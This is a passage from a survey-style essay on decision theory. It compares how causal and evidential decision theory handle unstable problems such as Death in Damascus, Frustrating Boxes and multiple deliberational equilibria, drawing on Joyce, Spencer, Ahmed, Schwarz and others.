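This doubt is stronger against Death than against the evil genius, who only has to be right 60% of the time. A slight tendency to reach for the vial on your right when you have nothing else to go on might be enough for that. Joyce would also have trouble using Lu's argument, because Joyce's definition of a Newcomb problem ties each act to an earlier brain state. If a brain state can reveal that you will take one box, it's hard to see why one couldn't reveal which vial you will pick.

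Lu explains the urge to pay with two stories about a penalty kick. The goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and you have a gadget that will randomise the direction of your kick but leave a small scar on your hand. In the first story, he watches your muscles and face as you approach the ball. You should use the gadget, and causal decision theory implies this too, because he hasn't made his prediction yet. In the second, he decides which way to dive as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget would now get you only a scar, and that people want to pay Ahmed's fee because they imagine that Death, like the first goalkeeper, is still watching.

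But the goalkeeper with his eyes closed still saves about 99% of penalties taken without the gadget, while players who use it score half of theirs. Someone who would pay for Ahmed's coin will probably want to use the gadget in both stories. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists will do badly if Death really can foresee their choices and they can't randomise for themselves, but blames this on the bizarre situation rather than the theory.

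### Frustrating Boxes

This problem also arises when you have no coin to toss. In Spencer's Frustrating Boxes, you can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor forecast that you would take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she forecast that you would take the envelope, she tossed a coin to decide which box got the $100.

Suppose she is right 90% of the time, and her mistakes are split evenly between the two options you don't take. If you settle on A, there is a 5% chance that she forecast B and put the money in A, and a 5% chance that she forecast the envelope, in which case A has an even chance of holding the money. So A is worth 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 50 = $7.50. The other values are calculated the same way.

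| Your state of mind | U(A) | U(B) | U(envelope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on A | 7.50 | 92.50 | 40 |
| Settled on B | 92.50 | 7.50 | 40 |
| Settled on the envelope | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 40 |

No option is ratifiable, because whichever one you settle on, another is worth more. In equilibrium, you are evenly split between the boxes, so causal decision theory permits either box and forbids the envelope. Spencer reports a strong intuition that you may take the envelope but neither box.

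The case is adapted from the Frustrater, which Spencer and Wells presented in *Why Take Both Boxes?* as a counterexample to causal decision theory. In the original, the predictor puts $50 in each box if she predicts that you will take the envelope. Spencer and Wells also give a realistic version, in which a commuter can go home by either of two highways or by ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but the commuter doesn't know which is which. Because commuters tend to think alike, choosing a highway is evidence that it is the congested one.

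Joyce's distinction between the two menus applies here too. If you first had to decide whether to take the envelope, and could choose a box only afterwards, then according to causal decision theory you should take it. Spencer and Wells reply that this is a different decision problem, so it doesn't remove the counterexample.

### Why aren't the box-takers rich?

People who take the envelope always get $40, while people who take a box get $7.50 on average. This supports a "why ain'cha rich?" argument, which is an argument that a way of choosing is irrational because people who use it predictably end up worse off.

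The best-known argument of this kind is that you should take one box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the two groups had different opportunities, because the million was there for most one-boxers to take but not for most two-boxers. Among people whose boxes had the same contents, two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

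Spencer points out that this reply doesn't work for Frustrating Boxes. Everyone there faces a $40 envelope, a box with $100 and an empty box, so everyone could have had the $100 by choosing differently. The predictor's coin toss makes this true even of people who take the envelope. In the original Frustrater, they have usually been offered two boxes with $50 in each, so they couldn't have got $100.

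Ahmed prefers a different notion of opportunity, on which a prize counts as an opportunity for you if your confidence that you will get it depends on what you currently intend. In Newcomb's problem, people have equal opportunities in Ahmed's sense but unequal ones in the causal sense. In Frustrating Boxes, their opportunities are equal in both senses, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference in wealth.

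Spencer says that Joyce is well aware of such arguments and tries to develop ways to resist them. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) cites Joyce's chapter as treating the Frustrater as equivalent to Ahmed's case. This suggests that Joyce would say the same about the envelope as about the coin. In equilibrium each box is worth $50 to you, so taking the envelope would cost you $10 in expected value.

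Joyce could add that someone who takes A and finds it empty has more reason to wish they had taken B than to wish they had taken the envelope. But they could not have known this in advance, and if they had been the sort of person who takes B, the money would probably have been in A. Solomon correctly notes that the low average for box-takers depends on the probability of each forecast given your act, which causal decision theorists already refuse to use. But in Newcomb's problem, they could also explain why the richer group was richer without saying it had chosen better.

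Following the intuition about the envelope also has a drawback, which Spencer and Wells illustrate with a case they call the Semi-Frustrater. You press a white or a black button to get the contents of the matching box. One box has $100, and you get an extra $5 for using your right hand. The predictor puts the $100 in the box she thinks you won't choose. She correctly predicts about 90% of right-handed presses but only 50% of left-handed ones. Right-handers therefore average $15 and left-handers $50, although exactly $105 is available to each of them.

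Spencer and Wells conclude that you should use your left hand. But wherever the $100 is, pressing a given button with your right hand gets you $5 more than pressing it with your left. They must therefore reject dominance, which was the simplest argument for two-boxing. They still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because they think you can know both that you will two-box and that two-boxing has the highest U. In the Semi-Frustrater, you can't know this about any option. A causal decision theorist might instead conclude that intuitions about frustrating predictors are unreliable.

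Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to get past the clash of intuitions with the principle that rational agents should prefer a decision where some option is sure to yield a given sum to one where every option yields less. Suppose you can enter a room where you will get $35 or one where you will face the Frustrater. In the second room, you can be sure of $40 by taking the envelope. But if you know that you always follow causal decision theory, you expect to take a box there and get almost nothing, so you prefer the $35. Spencer thinks the mistake is being disposed to take a box, and he doesn't think the preference for $35 is irrational for someone who expects to choose that way. To resist this argument, Joyce would have to accept that a perfectly rational person can have reason to avoid their own future rational choices.

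### Risk aversion and its limits

Solomon thinks the appeal of the envelope comes from risk aversion. In Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring it. At the equilibrium above, a 50% chance of $100 is then worth 0.25 × 100 = $25, which is less than the envelope.

If you deliberate using these cautious values, you no longer rule out the envelope. With the 90% predictor, Solomon finds an equilibrium in which you are about 85% likely to take the envelope and 7% likely to take each box, and all three options are worth 40. This makes the envelope permissible, though Spencer and Wells think it is required. Causal decision theorists who consider this kind of risk aversion irrational can instead reject the intuition, as they already reject similar ones in other cases involving sure things.

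Risk aversion can't explain why you would pay for the coin. In equilibrium, each vial gives you a 50% chance of survival, and so does the coin, so a cautious person discounts them equally and saves the fee by choosing a vial. The coin is just as likely to make your situation riskier as safer, since it raises your chance of survival from 0 to 0.5 if you were about to drink the poison and lowers it from 1 to 0.5 if you were about to drink the water. Solomon concludes that Joyce was wrong to treat the two cases as equivalent. Risk aversion doesn't help explain the Semi-Frustrater case either, since using your right hand gets you $5 more whichever box has the money.

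A theory that recommends both the envelope and two-boxing is also hard to find. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, proposes one that evaluates each act by how much better or worse it would be than its rival if you had settled on that act. Suppose the Frustrater is never wrong. If you settle on a box, the envelope would have been $40 better, and if you settle on the envelope, a box would have been only $10 better. Gallow's theory therefore recommends the envelope.

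But Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, point out that this changes if you double the money in the boxes to $200. If you settle on the envelope, a box would now have been $60 better, so the theory recommends taking a box, even though the predictor is just as good at making sure you choose an empty one. Spencer's alternative theory still recommends the envelope. But it has a problem in a hybrid of the Frustrater and Newcomb's problem, where a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if she forecast that you would pay $20 for the envelope. Spencer's theory recommends paying, although you could take the same envelope for free.

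## Must a rational agent deliberate until equilibrium?

Joyce's replies to Egan and Ahmed both assume that you shouldn't act until your beliefs have settled. The main argument for this is that a choice should use all your relevant evidence, and your own leanings are evidence, as they were in Murder Lesion.

But this argument shows only that you should use the evidence you already have, not that you should keep deliberating to get more. Armendt accepts the first requirement but not the second.

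### Armendt's Simple Response

On Armendt's view, causal decision theory evaluates your options at every moment of deliberation, and each evaluation is correct for the beliefs you have at that moment. In Egan's original version of Murder Lesion, a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and refraining 0. Mary starts out thinking that she probably won't shoot and would hit if she did, so the theory endorses shooting. Once she prefers shooting, she becomes confident that she has the lesion and would miss, so the theory then endorses refraining.

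Armendt argues that Egan takes the endorsement that fits Mary's initial beliefs and mistakenly holds the theory to it after her beliefs have changed. He calls this reply the Simple Response. He adds that the intuition in favour of refraining comes from stopping deliberation after one step, for no stated reason. If Mary took another step, she would notice that she now leans towards refraining, conclude that she probably lacks the lesion, and once again prefer shooting.

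Suppose you stop deliberating at the starting point of Joyce's version, where shooting is worth 2 and refraining 0. Armendt thinks you should shoot. Joyce thinks that if further deliberation is free, you aren't yet in a position to act, and the theory's advice is its equilibrium advice, which is to pick between shooting and refraining. If further deliberation isn't free, Armendt expects Joyce to agree that you may stop early, since Full Information covers only free evidence. So they disagree only about people who could have kept deliberating for free. Armendt allows that continuing might be advisable for them, but thinks someone who stops and shoots has still applied causal decision theory correctly.

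Joyce's position is stronger when you can predict how deliberation will change your probabilities. At the start of his example, you can calculate that your probability of shooting will rise from 0.24 to 0.32. If you trust the process, it's hard to justify keeping the lower figure. Arntzenius goes further and says that an ideally rational person is always in equilibrium, and that the rounds of deliberation only help to show that an equilibrium exists. Armendt replies that finding the equilibrium beliefs is very hard when the payoffs and correlations are uneven, so real people need a shortcut.

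He offers a shortcut, "just pick", which he thinks all three accounts can endorse. Once you recognise that a problem is unstable, you can choose among the options that would be tied in equilibrium without working out which beliefs would make them tie. This advice fits Joyce's view better than Armendt's, because someone who still values shooting at 2 has no tie to break.

Their disagreement doesn't affect Ahmed's paid coin toss, since the coin doesn't have the highest U at any stage of deliberation.

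Ahmed has also argued that causal decision theorists can't escape Egan's verdicts by appealing to beliefs that change during deliberation. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz answers him using another of Egan's cases, Psycho Button. Pressing button A kills all psychopaths, which is worth 10 to you if you aren't one and −90 if you are. Only a psychopath would press it. Button B does the same for a fee of 1, but pressing it isn't evidence of psychopathy.

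If you had to press one of the buttons, A would be better than B by 1 whether or not you were a psychopath. If you could press B or do nothing, you should press B, since you are confident that you aren't a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists must also prefer A to doing nothing.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on your other options. When the alternative is B, you become certain that you will press A and that you are a psychopath, so A is worth −90. When the alternative is doing nothing, you reach equilibrium with a 10% chance of pressing A and a 10% chance of being a psychopath, and A is worth 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Ahmed's argument works only if the same beliefs support all three comparisons, but no rational agent would have the same beliefs in all three situations.

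### Can you predict what you are deciding?

These replies all assume that you can have probabilities for your own acts while choosing between them. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny this, and Levi's slogan for the view is that deliberation crowds out prediction.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, explain why this is true if you define degrees of belief as Frank Ramsey did in 1926, by the bets you would accept. Suppose someone offers you a ticket for 70 cents that pays $1 if you raise your hand in the next minute. You can buy the ticket, raise your hand and make 30 cents, however unlikely you thought you were to raise it. The ticket gives you a reason to raise your hand, so your willingness to buy it doesn't measure how confident you were that you would.

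In a 2002 paper that Liu and Price quote, Joyce replies that this makes such probabilities hard to measure, not incoherent. He thinks deliberation "does not 'crowd out' prediction; it mandates it". One reason is that your beliefs about what you will decide are part of what causes you to act. Another is that you see an act as under your control only if you are sure you would do it if you decided to, and Joyce thinks this conditional belief requires unconditional probabilities for the decision and the act. Liu and Price point out that the second reason fails if you treat conditional probabilities as basic, as Ramsey did.

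Joyce agrees with Levi's side that "I'm likely to do this, so I should" is bad reasoning. Causal decision theory avoids this reasoning because an act's probability affects U only through the probabilities of the states.

You might also worry that Joyce lets people believe whatever they like about their own acts. He accepts something close to this, which he calls the *evidential autonomy thesis* in a 2007 paper. On this thesis, you may ignore any evidence about what you are likely to do while you are deliberating, because beliefs about your own decisions are self-fulfilling. If becoming more confident that you will decide to stay makes you more likely to decide it, your new confidence is evidence for itself.

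Liu and Price conclude that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief. Ramsey reserved "belief" for states that respond to evidence, and thought you form beliefs about your act only after forming the intention. Both accounts treat deciding what to do as different from discovering a fact about yourself.

Levi's slogan therefore doesn't seriously threaten the model of deliberation. Liu and Price note that Ramsey could allow you to form a belief about your act after each step, once you see how far your intention has developed. You could then use that belief as evidence about the lesion. But the autonomy thesis creates a different difficulty for Joyce in problems where the outcome depends on what you expected to do at the start.

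### When there are several equilibria

Murder Lesion and Death in Damascus each have one equilibrium, so your starting beliefs don't matter much. They matter a lot if the predictor rewards you for doing what she forecast. Suppose you can take either an envelope containing $70 or a closed box. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in the box if she forecast that you would take it, and nothing otherwise.

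| P(box) | U(box) | U(envelope) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (settled on the envelope) | 10 | 70 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 74 | 70 |
| 1 (settled on the box) | 90 | 70 |

If you start out less than 75% confident that you will take the box, the envelope looks better and you become certain that you will take the envelope. If you start out more than 75% confident, you become certain that you will take the box. Both acts are ratifiable. There is also an equilibrium at exactly 75%, but even the slightest change in your confidence, up or down, will lead you away from it.

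So two people with the same payoffs and the same opinion of the predictor can be required to do different things because they started with different expectations about what they would do. The autonomy thesis says that you may ignore the evidence that would naturally guide those expectations, such as how often people like you take the box. If so, nothing seems to determine which expectations you should start with.

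You could always start from complete uncertainty about your choice, like the agent in Schwarz's example of Skyrms's method in *Back to ratificationism?*. Here you would then settle on the envelope, although people who settle on the box expect $20 more.

In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz lists three views on which equilibria are acceptable: all of them, only those you could reach by suitable deliberation, or only the best. He prefers the last. In a comment on a blog post by Pruss (2025), he recommends ignoring any prior evidence about your choice and going straight to the best equilibrium, which here means taking the box.

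This gives an attractive answer, but it is awkward for a causal decision theorist. The $90 and the $70 come from different beliefs about what is in the box, and they are also the V values of the two acts. Choosing the best equilibrium therefore means using evidential decision theory to choose among the ratifiable acts. Pruss himself is more pessimistic. After trying a rule that he calls gerrymandered and can't extend beyond two options, he suspects there may be no good general way to make decisions when you have probabilistic information about how you will choose.

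### When indecision is dangerous

Schwarz's argument that some problems have no equilibrium depends on what it means to be undecided. For Arntzenius, being undecided is just being unsure what you will do. Schwarz treats it as a state that causes behaviour, in which some chancy process below conscious reasoning eventually selects an act. He wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, which must connect the agent's beliefs with what it does, not just with what it expects to do.

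If indecision is a state of this kind, a predictor might foresee how it will be resolved. Suppose Death always foresees this, but is right only 60% of the time about people who make a definite decision. As before, dying is worth −10 and surviving 0.

| Your state of mind | What you can expect | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on Aleppo | −6 | −6 | −4 |
| Settled on Damascus | −6 | −4 | −6 |
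| Evenly undecided | −10 | −5 | −5 |

Whichever city you settle on, the other is better by 2, and if you stay undecided, either city is better by 5. Schwarz considers saying that every response is forbidden, that decision theory has no advice to give, or that it is indeterminate what you may do. But he is tempted to say that you should decide on a city, even though neither is ratifiable, because any objection to your choice would apply equally to the other city.

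Gallow excludes indecision from the options because including it would make the theory contradict itself. It would forbid indecision, which is worth −10 wherever Death is, but it would also leave you with a probability of 1/2 for each city, which is hard to distinguish from being undecided.

Joyce could accept that you should just decide on a city, since picking one immediately is roughly what he recommends. But the pick would have to count as a definite decision. If Death foresees picks as well as he foresees other ways of resolving indecision, anyone who follows Joyce's advice will die.

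Schwarz's other example adds a third city, Homs, where someone is waiting to torture you. The god Dionysos has probably foreseen where you will go, even if you choose the city by resolving indecision. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will be in that city to involve you in a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will poison everyone in Aleppo and Damascus.

| | Forecast: Aleppo | Forecast: Damascus | Forecast: Homs |
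|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable option, because if you settle on it you expect gas in the other cities. On Schwarz's account, indecision between Aleppo and Damascus isn't stable, since you would expect the orgy in whichever city you ended up in, and going straight to either would give you a chance of avoiding it. So if rationality strictly requires a ratifiable choice or stable indecision, it seems you must go to Homs and be tortured. Schwarz thinks you could defend this as two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that you regret the forecast but can't change it. But he is also tempted to allow an unratifiable choice.

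Joyce's model does better here because it treats indecision as a matter of belief. If Dionysos is never wrong and you are evenly split between Aleppo and Damascus, each is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so you may pick either of the first two. But Homs is also an equilibrium. If you start out more than about 66% confident that you will go there, with the rest of your confidence split evenly between the other two, you will end up certain of it. Joyce therefore avoids Schwarz's conclusion only for people who didn't already expect to make the terrible choice of going to Homs.

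### When deliberation weakens the correlation

We have so far assumed that P(K | A) stays the same throughout deliberation. Eells rejected this assumption in his tickle defence of evidential decision theory, because he thought a predictor could foresee a rational person's act only through beliefs and desires that the person can come to know.

Skyrms tested this idea by modelling evidential deliberators, who become more confident that they will perform whichever act has the higher V. He assumed that the correlation between act and prediction disappears as deliberators approach certainty about what they will do. On this assumption, deliberation in Newcomb's problem has two stable endpoints. Depending on their starting beliefs, deliberators either become certain that they will take both boxes or get stuck almost certain that they will take only one.

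Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption by letting P(million | one-box) and P(million | two-box) move towards each other throughout deliberation, however confident you are about your act. With a 99% predictor they start 0.98 apart, so you lean towards one-boxing at first. But one-boxing has the higher V only while the gap is more than 0.001, since it gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. Once the gap is smaller than that, you start leaning towards two-boxing and end up certain that you will take both boxes.

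Skyrms's agent gets stuck because deliberation stops when the two acts have the same V. Huttegger objects that your act is still correlated with the prediction at that point, so you may learn more by deliberating further. This objection seems fair, but his result depends on deliberation revealing everything the predictor used. If you think the predictor knows things about how you decide that you can't discover by reflection, the correlation may never disappear. Huttegger says that you then don't see yourself as acting purely on your beliefs, your desires and your decision rule. He adds that a causal decision theorist in this position would still take both boxes, but would have to believe that something other than their reasons was influencing them.

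In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applies Huttegger's model to a version of Death in Damascus where survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1. Evidential deliberators prefer to stay when P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and P(Death in Aleppo | flee) add up to more than 0.9, and to flee when they add up to less. If the two probabilities move towards their average at the same rate, which Khan considers the most plausible version, their sum never changes, so the deliberators' starting beliefs determine what they do. In Newcomb's problem, their preference depends on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, and any process that brings these together will eventually make the difference small enough for them to prefer taking both boxes.

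For a Death who is right 99% of the time about either city, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. They add up to 1, so you end up certain that you will stay. Joyce's agent is indifferent when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, and the probability of fleeing is then about 0.45 too. (Khan gives 0.474 for the probability of fleeing, but the two acts aren't tied at that value.) Khan says the evidential deliberator can reach the same place only if the two probabilities don't take the shortest path towards each other and the two processes run at exactly the right relative speeds. She reasonably calls this reconciliation forced.

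However, Khan compares an evidential agent for whom the correlation disappears with a causal agent for whom it doesn't. If Joyce's agent deliberated in Huttegger's way, the probability that Death is in Aleppo would approach 0.5 whichever act the agent leaned towards. Staying would then be worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the causal agent would stay too. The two theories would agree, but staying and fleeing would no longer be tied, as they are in Joyce's account.

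Joyce therefore needs the correlation to persist through deliberation. His definition of Newcomb's problem can secure this for that case. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) requires that nothing you know, including how your deliberation is going, should change how reliable you think the prediction is given your act. Neal matches this requirement to part of Joyce's fourth condition. By that standard, Huttegger's deliberator no longer faces Newcomb's problem by the time they decide to take both boxes. But the definition doesn't cover Murder Lesion or Death in Damascus, so Joyce has to assume that in those cases, however well you come to know your own reasons, your choice will still give you new evidence about the lesion or about where Death is waiting.
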